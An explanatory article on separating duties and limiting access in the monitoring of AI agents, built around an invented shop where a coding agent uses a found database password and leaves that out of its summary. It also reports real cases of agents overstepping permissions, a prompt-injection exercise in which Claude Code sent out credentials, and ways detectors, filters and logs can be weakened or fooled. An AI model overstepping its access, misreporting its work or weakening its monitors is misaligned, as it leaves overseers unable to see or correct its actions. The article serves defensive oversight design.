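# Separation of Duties and Access Control in the Monitoring of AI Agents

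## What the monitoring of AI agents consists of and who can weaken it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by using tools. It reads files, runs commands, queries databases or sends messages, and chooses the next step after each result. Many organisations monitor their agents by recording what they do, using software to flag suspicious actions, and having people review what it flags. People with power over any part of this process can weaken it. One person may be able to change the software, another to delete records, and another to dismiss a warning. Separation of duties and access control are long-established methods for dividing such powers so that no single person or agent can do something wrong and also erase the evidence.

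The conduct at issue is often mundane. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6, the AI developer's most capable model in February, very rarely took somewhat security-sensitive actions on its own initiative. For example, it tried to force changes onto the main branch of a code repository and used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

### One session, from transcript to case

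An invented session illustrates the parts of monitoring. Marta, an engineer at an online shop, asks a coding agent why some customers get two refund emails. The agent reads the email code and runs the tests but doesn't find the cause. It then finds the password to the live customer database in a configuration file. Although nobody has told it to use that password, it logs in and retrieves forty rows of names, addresses and refund amounts. It finds the duplicate entries, writes a fix and sends it to Marta with a two-line summary that doesn't mention the database access.

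*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around the model keeps a running list of messages. The software starts the list with the standing instructions and the user's request, then adds every model output and tool result until the task ends. This list is the *transcript*, the full record of one session. It contains much that the user never sees, in this case the password, the login and all forty rows.

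The first way to weaken monitoring is to prevent a session from leaving a transcript. An administrator might grant an *exemption*, a setting that keeps a user, a system or a kind of action from being logged or flagged. An engineer might start the agent on a machine without logging. Either could do so without a bad motive. At Anthropic in February, a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of the AI supervisor for coding sessions, some because they handled user data that required privacy protections the supervisor could not yet provide. Employees also occasionally ran small prototype agents from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted permissions.

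Marta's transcript goes into a log, alongside records from other systems, such as the database's own list of logins. The people who run the log decide which details it includes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an action record connect the original request, the permissions, the policy in force, the tool call, the data touched, the time, and any check or escalation. Without the field for data touched, Marta's session would look like routine debugging. Records can also be lost by accident. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two programs wrote to the same file at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A gap in the log is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but it isn't evidence of innocence either, because an event that nobody observed may still have happened, as Brömme (2026) insists in *Intrusion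 Detection for Agentic Processes*.

A *detector* then reads the transcript. A detector is any rule or AI model that marks suspicious transcripts or log entries, and each mark is called a *flag*. The shop's detector is a language model that compares what the user asked for with what the agent did, and it flags the database login. Somebody can weaken the detector by raising its threshold, rewording its instructions, or removing the line about credentials. One small edit affects every later session, and its visible effect is fewer flags, which looks like an improvement.

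Most flags are false alarms, so a second program filters them before a person sees any. A flag that passes the filter is an *alert*. Closing a flag or an alert without further action is a *dismissal*, whether a person or software does it, so whoever writes the filter's rules can dismiss many flags at once. For example, if a colleague had added a rule a month earlier that database logins during work on the refund code are normal, the filter would have dismissed the flag on Marta's session, and no person would have seen it.

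Without that rule, the alert reaches a reviewer, who opens the transcript and sees forty customers' information. The reviewer may dismiss the alert ("she has database access anyway") or open a *case*, an investigation with its own notes, evidence and outcome. An investigator then makes less visible choices, such as whether to examine only this session or three months of sessions. When the case closes, the transcript and notes stay in storage until their deletion date. A storage administrator can delete them sooner, or shorten the retention period so that the scheduled deletion happens earlier.

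Colleagues can undo some of this afterwards. A second reviewer can reopen a wrongly dismissed alert if the transcript still exists, and an engineer can run a repaired detector over last month's sessions. But nobody can review a session that left no record, and a deleted record can't be recovered unless a copy exists elsewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 tutorial on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, warned against relying too heavily on a system's own record of break-ins, because a clever attacker can undo the record too.

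They also noticed that a list of permissions never fully shows what a user can do. To find out whether a user, O'Hara in their example, can get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, can change the access list, or can change who may change it. A reviewer at Marta's shop who has no right to delete transcripts can still delete them if she can appoint herself storage administrator.

### Separation of duties, least privilege and dual authorisation

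Bookkeepers faced this problem long before programmers did. *Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it and hide it alone. The clerk who enters a supplier's invoice is not allowed to approve the payment, and a third person compares the bank statement with the books. A clerk who invents a supplier must then fool or recruit the approver, and the person checking the bank statement may still discover the fraud.

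Jing traces separation of duties to accounting and financial workflow, and it is still in force in accounting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets internal control rules for federal managers. Under its *Federal Internal Control Standards* (May 2025), managers consider separating the power to approve transactions, the custody of assets, and the keeping of the books. For computer systems, the aim is that no individual controls all the critical stages of a process or overrides the automated ones. Monitoring records are both the asset and the books, which is a reason to control them more strictly than most company data. NIST, the US standards institute, has a closely applicable rule in its catalogue of security controls. Under that rule, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the security staff who administer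 access should not also administer audit.

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. A hotel cleaner's key card, for example, opens the rooms on one floor during one shift, but not the office safe. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every user and every program to run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", so that accidents would do less damage and investigators would have fewer programs to examine when somebody misused a privilege. Applying the principle at Marta's shop would have kept the live password out of any file the agent could read, so there would have been nothing to flag.

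*Dual authorisation* is a technical requirement that two people approve an action before it takes effect. For example, some bank safe-deposit boxes open only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Saltzer and Schroeder, who called the idea separation of privilege and credited it to R. Needham, explained that different people or organisations can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Dual authorisation differs from separation of duties in that two people approve the same action instead of doing different jobs within a process.

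The requirement has to be enforced technically, because a policy that says "ask a colleague first" still lets one person act alone. The approval must also apply to the exact action that will be carried out. Jing built a gate that had to approve an agent's actions before they ran. The first version checked only a description of the action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals, until Jing made each approval valid only once. The same problems can arise between people. If Marta's colleague approves "a small fix to the filter" and the fix changes afterwards, the shop has two signatures for a change that only one person decided on.

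### Four parties who could weaken monitoring

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in computer security is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The field had begun with outside intruders in mind. With AI agents, four parties that could weaken monitoring are worth planning for.

The agent itself can weaken its monitoring, even without hostile intent. An agent told to speed up a slow system might find that logging is slowing it down and turn logging off. Pirch and colleagues suggest treating an agent the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose requests a separate program must check. Written instructions are a poor substitute for that check. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. They let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations.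 An agent can also affect an AI detector without any permissions, because the detector reads what the agent reads and writes. Brömme treats this as a separate attack surface. For example, if the agent read a comment in the shop's code saying that security had approved all database access, that comment would appear in the transcript the detector judges.

A dishonest insider already has legitimate access and may know which detectors run. They could have an agent copy customer data and then dismiss the alert, or arrange an exemption beforehand. When Anthropic described how it protects its model weights, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it claimed to stop, because defending against them would take more security investment than it had yet made.

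An outsider using stolen credentials appears in the software as the employee they were stolen from. Some defences work against such an outsider but not against an insider working from an approved network location. For example, Anthropic requires holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and its systems refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login is of little use on the thief's own machines.

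The honest employee under time pressure is probably the most common of the four. This person switches off a noisy detector at night and forgets to turn it back on, or rushes through the last thirty alerts before a holiday. Anthropic's engineers usually see an agent's unlisted commands before they run, but the company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought this was likely because reviewers nearly always find nothing and so stop being careful. Most users had also set code changes and simple commands to go through automatically. Extra approvals can make this worse. People bypass security when the official process is slow, according to *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy head of information security. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use in their design principles for much the same reason.

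The same division of powers helps against all four because it works without anyone knowing the motive. A thief with a reviewer's password can dismiss alerts but cannot delete the transcripts. An agent running with Marta's access cannot change the detectors if Marta cannot. The tired engineer's change does not take effect until a rested colleague approves it. This is useful because, according to Clinton, an agent drifting from its user's intent is indistinguishable from an insider attack, and whoever is on duty may have to act before learning which it is.

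Separation of duties reduces the risk of dishonesty but cannot remove it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state guideline, says that as a general principle, malicious collusion between authorised people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. GAO concedes that separation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who give dual authorisation, which makes collusion harder to sustain. It also advises them to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approver when public safety needs an immediate response. Where there are too few staff to divide the work, GAO calls for managers to design other controls, and Missouri gives closer personnel security and more auditing as examples.

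A second approver guards against honest error to the extent that their mistakes are independent of the first approver's. Suppose each of two approvers overlooks one bad detector change in ten. If their oversights are independent, both miss the same change one time in a hundred. If the second approves whatever the first approved, the figure stays at one in ten. The same applies to software. Brömme points out that two distinct sources of evidence are not necessarily independent, and that one has to ask who controls each and whether both can fail in the same way. In February, Anthropic had Claude models watching Claude sessions, filtering the flags and summarising what was left. That does not prove the models share a blind spot, but anyone who claims they don't has to show it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that any record marked "verified" name the checker, the evidence and the checker's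 separation from the actor, and state the shared assumptions where full independence is impossible. Brömme concludes that detection gives no meaningful assurance if a single adversary controls the agent, every source of observation and the rules for judging those sources.

### What differs from monitoring staff

Much of what companies have practiced in decades of monitoring employees' computer use also applies to AI agents, but agents' records can reveal more. A conventional log might show that an employee opened a customer table at 14:10, while an agent's transcript would contain the table itself. Anyone reviewing that transcript could see the details of forty customers who never dealt with the agent, along with a working password. This material also spreads easily to other systems. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the activity stream that customers can send to their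 security systems includes the text of prompts by default. Clinton advises settling any privacy objections before turning the stream on. Permission to read the records should therefore be restricted separately from permission to change or delete them.

When a monitor raises too many flags for people to read in full, control over them shifts from reviewers to the filtering software. Anthropic reported that its supervisor for coding sessions produced about 10,000 positives a week, of which a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 positives. At that ratio, the person who adjusts the filter determines what happens to far more flags than any reviewer does. There is also less time to contain an incident caused by an agent than one caused by a human insider. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider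 incident, which is far too long given how fast agents work.

Finally, employees act under their own names, but many agents run on the credentials of the person who started them, though some have their own accounts. The shop's database recorded only a login with a valid password. Unless the log separates Marta's actions from her agent's, an investigator cannot tell whom to ask about them. If Marta had been allowed to edit the filter, her agent might have been able to edit it too.

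## Dividing the powers among roles

Somebody at Marta's shop has to be able to change detectors, dismiss alerts and delete old records, so the shop can only decide who holds these powers. Most business software assigns them through *roles*, which are named sets of permissions that go with a job. Whoever receives a role receives all of its permissions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* explains that roles spare administrators from assigning permissions to each person individually, but add risk when a role includes more access than the job needs.

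### Eight roles and their powers

One workable division uses eight roles. The agent team is the group that runs the agents, such as Marta and her fellow engineers.

| Power | Agent team | Detection engineer | Change approver | Reviewer | Investigator | Records keeper | Access administrator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start agents and set their tasks | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
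| Write a detector change | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Approve a detector change | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dismiss an alert or open a case | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Work on a case and close it | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Read transcripts | Own sessions | Test set | Test set | Alerts | Cases | – | – | Samples |
| Delete records that are due | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
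| Grant and remove access | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Read the log of what all the others did | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The records keeper can delete transcripts but not read them, because the job only requires deleting them on scheduled dates. The auditor can read a great deal but cannot change anything. The agent team can request a detector change or an exemption but cannot put either into effect. The access administrator's role is riskier than its single "Yes" suggests, as the worked example below will show.

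Eight roles form 28 pairs. Few organisations have eight people to spare for this work, so it helps to know what each ban prevents.

| Keep apart | What one person could do with both | When the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| Detection engineer and change approver | Write a rule that treats all database logins as normal, and approve it | On the same change |
| Agent team and either detector role | Loosen the detector that keeps flagging their own agent | Always |
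| Agent team and reviewer or investigator | Dismiss the alert, or close the case, on their own session | On their own sessions |
| Detection engineer and reviewer | Raise a threshold to shorten their own queue of alerts | Always |
| Reviewer and investigator | Dismiss an alert, then lead the inquiry into why nobody acted on it | On the same case |
| Records keeper and agent team, detection engineer, reviewer or investigator | Delete the transcript that shows what they did or missed | Always |
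| Access administrator and any other role | Take a missing power without asking anybody | Always |
| Auditor and any other role | Certify their own work | Always |

These bans cover 24 of the 28 pairs. The change approver may also serve as reviewer, investigator or records keeper, and the detection engineer may investigate cases, though preferably not an incident that the engineer's own detector missed. Even if the shop applied every ban permanently, six people could fill the eight roles, with the records keeper also approving detector changes and the detection engineer also investigating.

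The bans on granting oneself access and on deleting one's own traces date back to at least 2006, when the trade publication Datamation gave both as basic examples of segregation of duties, as auditors usually call separation of duties. People should not be able to grant themselves rights and then use them, or carry out a transaction and then delete its logs. This division assumes that every role holder is human. AI agents can defeat it by approving one another's requests, a weakness that Jing takes from an industry analysis.

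### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

A sentence in a policy such as "reviewers may not delete records" can mean several different things to the software that enforces it.

*Static separation* limits the roles a person may hold at all, by barring any user from holding n or more roles from a conflicting set. If the set is reviewer, records keeper and access administrator, and n is 2, nobody may hold more than one of the three. The software only has to count a person's roles whenever an administrator assigns a new one, which is quick.

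The weakness is that it counts only the roles a person holds at that moment. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) gives the example of Bob, who is allowed to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with one to authorise payments, and Bob pays for his own order. He never held both permissions at once. The same could happen at the shop if a detection engineer submitted a change on Friday, moved to the approver role on Monday and approved it. Li and colleagues suggest clearing all unfinished tasks before removing a permission, or keeping a history of them. Removal can also take effect late. NIST notes that someone who leaves a group may keep access to a file until they next try to open it.

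*Dynamic separation* lets a person hold two conflicting roles but not use both in the same session (between logging in and logging out). A reviewer who is also the records keeper can get around this by logging in as reviewer to dismiss the alert, then logging out and back in as records keeper to delete the transcript. Li and colleagues conclude that session rules do not enforce separation of duties at all, and that their real purpose is least privilege. They help with that because a thief who hijacks an open session, or a tired employee who types the wrong command, can do less damage with one role active than with two. Buyers should be careful with the term "dynamic separation of duty", because some authors use it for session rules and others for history-based rules, which are much stronger.

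Under *history-based separation*, the software records who performed each step in a case and refuses the next step to anyone who has already taken a conflicting one. Two engineers can then both write and approve detector changes, as long as neither approves their own. Marta could take a turn as reviewer, provided the software never assigned her an alert from her own agent. The rule depends on an accurate history. The software cannot tell three people apart if they share one login, and anyone who can edit the history can bypass the rule.

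Static bans suit powers that apply to every record at once, such as deleting records and granting access, because a person can abuse these powers without working on any particular case. History-based bans suit reviewing, investigating and approving changes, where the risk is that people will judge their own work. Session rules can usefully supplement either kind of ban but can't replace it.

### Counting people instead of roles

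Bans on pairs of roles are meant to make a harmful act require several people. Li and colleagues state that goal separately from the bans. Their policy lists the n permissions that a sensitive task needs and sets a number k, where k is more than 1 and at most n. The arrangement is safe if no group of k − 1 users together holds all n permissions, so that completing the task takes at least k people. Kuhn (1997) had worked on the case where k is 2, in which no single user may hold every permission.

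Mutually exclusive roles do not guarantee this. The simplest failure is a role that contains every permission on the list, because a person who holds it needs no other role and so breaks no ban on combining roles. The bans can also fail because each one restricts a single person, while the goal restricts groups. Li and colleagues use the example of a purchase with four steps: ordering goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking the delivery, and authorising payment. The company wants at least three people involved, and it doesn't want anyone to both order and pay. Suppose it bans anyone from holding both a role that can order and the role that can pay. Alice can still check deliveries and authorise payments while Bob orders goods and matches invoices. Both obey the bans, but together they can pay for goods that never arrived.

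A ban can also stop working even if nobody changes it. If an administrator adds a delete button to the reviewer role to help clear out duplicates, the ban on being both reviewer and records keeper remains in force, but it no longer prevents one person from both reviewing and deleting records. Kuhn's remedy, as Li and colleagues describe it, is to require that a permission belonging to one of two exclusive roles belong to no other role. Together with the bans, this rule is enough to secure the two-person case, but it does not ensure that a particular company has banned the right pairs.

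It is therefore safer to check the goal directly. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves it quickly for every large input. But the difficulty grows with k, and a monitoring team will rarely want a k above 3. For k = 2, a program checks whether any one person has all the permissions. For k = 3, it checks every pair of people, and a company with 30 employees has only 435 pairs. An organisation can run that check every night, and again before each new grant takes effect.

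### Five people, five powers

Suppose the shop gives five people one power each. Femi changes detectors, Greta approves the changes, Ines closes alerts, Oskar deletes records and Ruth grants access. Marta's agent has read the forty customer rows, an alert is open, and somebody wants to hide the incident. They would have to close the alert and delete the transcript, so the list of permissions is {close an alert, delete a record}.

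On paper, hiding and erasing this incident takes two people, Ines and Oskar. Preventing an alert next time takes three, because Femi must weaken the detector, Greta must approve the change, and Oskar must delete the transcripts that a repaired detector might later flag. The shop therefore appears to meet its rule with k = 2.

In fact Ruth can do it alone. She makes herself a reviewer, closes the alert, makes herself a records keeper, deletes the transcript and removes both roles before going home, so the next morning the list of permissions is the same as it was the day before. A static ban on holding both roles would not have stopped her, because she can drop the first before taking the second, as Bob did. Li and colleagues miss this because they assume that holding some permissions never implies having another, but the power to grant access implies having all of them. Anyone who counts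 people this way needs to work out what each person could obtain before adding up what the group holds.

The fix is to require a second approver for every grant. Ruth can propose that she become a reviewer, but the software does not make the change until someone else, such as Greta, agrees. TIBCO's *PO4.11 Segregation of Duties*, part of the manual for a log-analysis product, includes a milder form of this rule, under which administrators confirm that the same person does not both request and grant access. With a second approver required, erasing the incident again takes at least two people, either Ines and Oskar or Ruth and Greta.

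It stays at two only if "grant" covers everything that has the same effect. Ruth could invent an employee, create an account for them and use it as the second approver, because the software checks only that two accounts approved. She could reset Ines's password and log in as Ines. She could add the power to delete to a role she already holds, or switch off the setting that requires a second approver. Each of these actions must also require Greta's agreement. So must using the owner account at the shop's cloud provider, which can usually override the monitoring software's restrictions. One person can still be allowed to remove somebody's access, since an administrator may have to lock out a thief within minutes, but a colleague should be told at once in case the person locked out was the only reviewer.

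The shop might want three people instead of two. If each deletion required a second person, Ines and Oskar would need a third, but Ruth and Greta could still give themselves every role involved, so the minimum would stay at two. An organisation that wants a higher minimum has to require more people for role grants as well, because extra signatures elsewhere don't constrain the people who control access.

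### Where standards and products draw the lines

Published standards require separation but mostly leave the choice of duties to the organisation. In NIST's catalogue the relevant control is AC-5, which has two parts: the organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, and it sets access permissions to match. The list of duties is a blank for the organisation to fill in. The accompanying discussion is more specific, and its rule against administering both access and audit addresses Ruth's case directly. The log of grants is the one place where her evening's work would show, and if she ran the log as well she could remove it from there too. (NIST's separate control AU-9 deals with protecting the log itself.)

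NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, so organisations must look at all of them together. An organisation could easily overlook that Ines, who has no delete button in the review tool, is still an administrator of the cloud storage where the transcripts sit. Another NIST control, on least privilege, treats choosing which events to audit and setting the parameters of intrusion detection as security functions that only authorised people may perform. A detector for AI agents fits that description well, so an organisation that follows NIST has good reason not to treat its detectors as ordinary code. However, STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5 for the moderate and high baselines, which are meant for systems where a breach would do serious harm or worse. A system that its owner has rated low-impact can meet its baseline without any separation of duties.

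Control A.5.3 of ISO 27001, the international standard against which companies certify their information security, reads in full, as given in Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*: "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." Its purpose is to reduce fraud, error and the circumvention of security controls, according to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 5.3*, and an organisation may leave the control out if it records a justification. A supplier's certificate is therefore weak evidence that nobody there can both dismiss an alert and delete the transcript. A customer who cares about this should ask to see which duties the supplier separated.

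The FISC security guidelines for financial institutions, revised in March 2020 and quoted by Unified Compliance, go a little further. They recommend separating the person who manages data from those who manage the system and the network, and dividing the system manager's authority so that people check one another. Under these guidelines, Oskar's job would be separate from Ruth's.

The closest published model for the role table is a commercial product. Microsoft Purview includes a tool for insider-risk work, which flags employees whose computer use suggests, for example, that they are stealing data. Microsoft provides six role groups for it:

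| Purview role group | Main powers | Closest role above |
|---|---|---|
| Admins | Configure policies and settings; request forensic captures; no access to alerts or cases | Detection engineer |
| Analysts | Work on alerts and cases; no access to forensic captures | Reviewer |
| Investigators | Work on alerts and cases; view forensic captures and the underlying content | Investigator |
| Auditors | View and export the audit log, and nothing else | Auditor |
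| Approvers | Approve requests for forensic captures | None |
| Insider Risk Management | Everything above | None |

Admins request forensic captures, which are recordings of what a user did on screen, and a separate group of approvers decides whether to allow them. Microsoft lists no approval step for policy changes, so an admin can apparently stop the system from flagging a certain kind of download without anyone else's consent. This arrangement is better at protecting employees from intrusive monitoring than at preventing an admin from carelessly weakening the monitoring. A company copying the model for AI agents would have to add a change approver and a records keeper.

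The last row contains the other gap. Microsoft offers the all-powerful group to organisations that prefer a single group, and a person in it can request a capture, approve it, investigate with it and export the audit log. Four broader administrator roles, including the global administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts, can also assign people to the insider-risk groups. Microsoft's instructions mention no second approval for these assignments, which leaves the company in the same position as the shop before its repair. Microsoft does advise keeping the number of global administrators small. An older Microsoft privacy guide described global administrators as having no access to the tool by default, but the current instructions give them the same permissions as the Admins group, so a company that set up its controls from the older guide should recheck them.

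### Delay and blurred responsibility

Engineers object that dividing powers slows work down, and they are right. The system that Jing built around the approval gate for agents cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Part of the benefit came from the sandbox, which limits what a program can access; without it, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. These figures are for software judging agents' commands and don't transfer to people approving one another's requests, but they do show that a gate can be worth having even when it blocks some legitimate work.

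The extra work depends heavily on which actions need a second person. Suppose Ines handles 200 alerts a week, while Femi changes a detector twice and Ruth makes three grants. Requiring a second signature on changes and grants adds five short interruptions a week. Requiring one on every alert adds 200, and people would soon stop reading the alerts they sign. Changes and grants also affect far more sessions than a single dismissal does, so a second signature is more valuable there. Li and colleagues note that, for the purchase, requiring a different person for each of the four steps may be too restrictive, and three people may be enough. MacEwan University's standard on segregation of duties cautions against looking only at system access, since that can overlook the business risk and the other controls that already address it.

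The complaint that dividing powers blurs responsibility is harder to dismiss. When two people sign for something, each may assume that the other has checked it, and each can blame the other if it goes wrong. This danger is real, but it shrinks when the two answer different questions. Femi can be responsible for whether a detector change works, and Greta for what the detector will no longer catch. If an incident then slips through, the log shows who wrote the change, who approved it and which question was answered wrongly. The usual alternative in a busy company is a single administrator account whose password several people know, which blurs responsibility far more.

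### Teams too small to separate everything

Many teams running agents do not have six people for this work, and some have two. They have to choose which separations to keep, and a sensible test is whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards. Deletion is the hardest to repair, so the most important separation is between deleting records and everything else. Control of grants is second, since whoever can grant access can undo the first separation. The rule that nobody reviews their own agent's sessions is third, and it takes almost no extra effort once two people are able to review. The approval of detector changes matters a good deal, but a bad change is reversible as long as the transcripts survive. When there are not enough people, the first separations to drop are those between the reviewer and the investigator and between the reviewer and the detection engineer.

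Guidance on ISO 27001, as summarised by the compliance-software vendor ISMS.online, allows activity monitoring, audit trails and management supervision as substitutes for separating duties. UpGuard's *AC-5*, a vendor's guide to the NIST control, suggests requiring two approvals, or sending a real-time alert when one user performs both sides of a divided process.

These substitutes differ in strength. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop something before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards, and wants managers to prioritise preventive controls where appropriate. Supervision, notices and later reviews are all detective. They suit detector changes and dismissals, which a team can reverse, but they are a poor defence against deletion, because the team would learn that Oskar had erased the transcript only after it was gone.

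To protect its records from deletion, a small team needs someone outside the team to hold a copy. Suppose the shop has only Marta, Femi and Ruth. Its logging software can copy each transcript, as the session runs, to an account owned by someone else, such as the parent company or an outside IT firm. None of the three can delete anything in that account or give themselves access to it. The outside firm only has to refuse to delete the transcripts early; it doesn't need to read them or understand agents. A small company can buy that service more easily than it can hire a records keeper.

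If the team has no one to approve changes, automatic notices can serve as a substitute. Whenever Femi edits a detector or Ruth grants access, the software sends the exact change to someone outside the team, perhaps the shop's owner. Neither Femi nor Ruth should be able to turn the notices off. A weekly message also helps, even when nothing has changed, because the owner will notice if it doesn't arrive. The notices have to be few and readable. An owner who receives fifty a week will set up a rule to archive them and miss the one showing that refund work no longer triggers the detector. The owner may well ask about that change if it is one of only five.

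Later review should be done by someone who was not involved. GAO observes that evaluations are more objective when the reviewers are not responsible for the activity, and it accepts evaluations across departments. Two small teams in the same company can therefore check each other's grants, detector changes and dismissals once a month, using the outside copy of the records. Up to a month could still pass before anyone checked a grant, and in that time Ruth could have used any power in the system. If the shop can manage only one true second approval, it should require it for her grants.

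## Keeping AI agents out of the roles that watch them

Marta's coding agent can end up with the powers of a detection engineer or records keeper, even though nobody at her shop would appoint it to either role. An agent often inherits its permissions from the account it runs under, without anyone deciding separately which ones it should have.

### How an agent gets power that nobody granted

The simplest way for an agent to gain a monitoring role is through an employee's credentials. If the agent logs in as an employee named Marta, every system treats its requests as hers. Suppose Marta helped set up the log storage two years ago and has forgotten that she still has administrator rights there. If she asks the agent to free some disk space, it could use those rights to delete last month's transcripts.

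Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a similar invented case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* because it uses its own privileges on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

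Inherited permissions contributed to an outage at Amazon in December 2025, though it did not involve monitoring. An engineer was using Kiro, the company's coding agent, when a service that shows cloud customers their spending went down. According to Futurism, employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, gave them the operator's permissions, and let the change through without a second person's approval. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, not AI, and a spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. On either account, the agent had more access than anyone intended. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

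An agent can also gain control of the detectors through the code. If the shop keeps its detectors in the same repository as its refund software, any agent with permission to edit the refund software can also edit the detectors. Suppose Marta asks the agent to make all the tests pass, one of the failing tests belongs to a detector, and the agent loosens the detector. An administrator who reads the list of permissions will see no problem, because it includes only "write to the repository", not "change detectors".

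Agents can also start other agents, and the Australian guidance warns that operators cannot always see them do it. If the new agent runs under an account with wider access, the first agent has in effect widened its own access. This matters more as companies give agents more to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which its engineers would have rejected outright a year earlier.

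### Separate identities and narrower permissions

The first remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic keys, that the organisation keep a registry of approved agents, and that its systems refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. The shop's database log would then show whether Marta or her agent logged in, so an investigator would no longer have to guess.

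Giving AI agents separate identities also lets an organisation count incidents involving them. In August 2026, members of the US Congress sent Anthropic a letter asking how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had evaded or disabled monitoring or modified its own permissions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A company whose agents all log in as employees would struggle to answer that question.

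It is still an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions. Anthropic suspects that the answer is a blend of the two. One workable blend is to record two names for every action, the agent's and that of the person who started it. The agent has its own permissions, and the person is responsible for the action.

A new identity with the same permissions as Marta's improves only the log, so the second remedy is to give the agent less access than its user has. Claude Cowork, for example, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) where the agent's code runs. It gives the virtual machine a key that has narrower permissions and works only for that session. An administrator can cancel the key without locking out the user.

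Anthropic describes an exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's internal defences are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have prevented this.

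The agent's permissions should also never exceed those of the person asking, so that an employee who may not read the logs cannot read them through an agent. The software has to check this at every request, because attackers can exploit a permission that is checked only at start-up, according to the Australian guidance. The same guidance would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing privileges on unless the grant expires and is recorded. For the shop, that means a sub-agent gets at most the privileges its parent has.

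### Detectors and logs out of reach

The third remedy is to ban agents outright from writing to detector settings, filter rules and exemptions. The access system can enforce this as a static separation by defining a set of roles that no agent identity may hold. Marta's agent also should not acquire her reviewer role in the weeks when she is reviewing.

Such a ban will annoy Femi, the shop's detection engineer, who wants an agent's help writing detectors. The agent can still help by working on a copy of the detectors and testing it against invented transcripts, as long as it cannot deploy its version.

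The operating system or the cloud provider's access controls should enforce the ban, rather than a written instruction. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the session can override such an instruction. They examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. An attacker who takes control of a program at that level may also gain control of its access checks.

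The fourth remedy is logging, and where it happens matters more than the log format. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. The shop could place one recorder between the agent and the language model, and another between the agent and its tools. Both would send copies of what they record to append-only storage under an account the agent cannot use. The agent software's own reports would then be a useful supplement to these records.

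Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, the isolation that contained the agent also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. It advises anyone building something similar to raise the issue with the security team early.

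The fifth remedy is to require a named human to approve every change to monitoring code. Keeping the detectors in a separate repository makes this easier. An organization with a single repository can mark certain folders and block any change to them until someone on a short list approves it. The marked folders should include the logging code, the scripts that install the detectors, and the file containing the list, since an agent that can edit the list can choose its own approver.

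This works only if Greta's approval requires something an agent cannot operate, such as a physical security key that she touches. Otherwise, an agent working in her browser could press the approve button itself. The software must also treat an agent's work as the work of whoever started the agent, so if Greta's agent wrote the change, someone else must approve it.

Approval requests also have to stay rare if people are to read them. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw.

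### What a gate outside the model achieved

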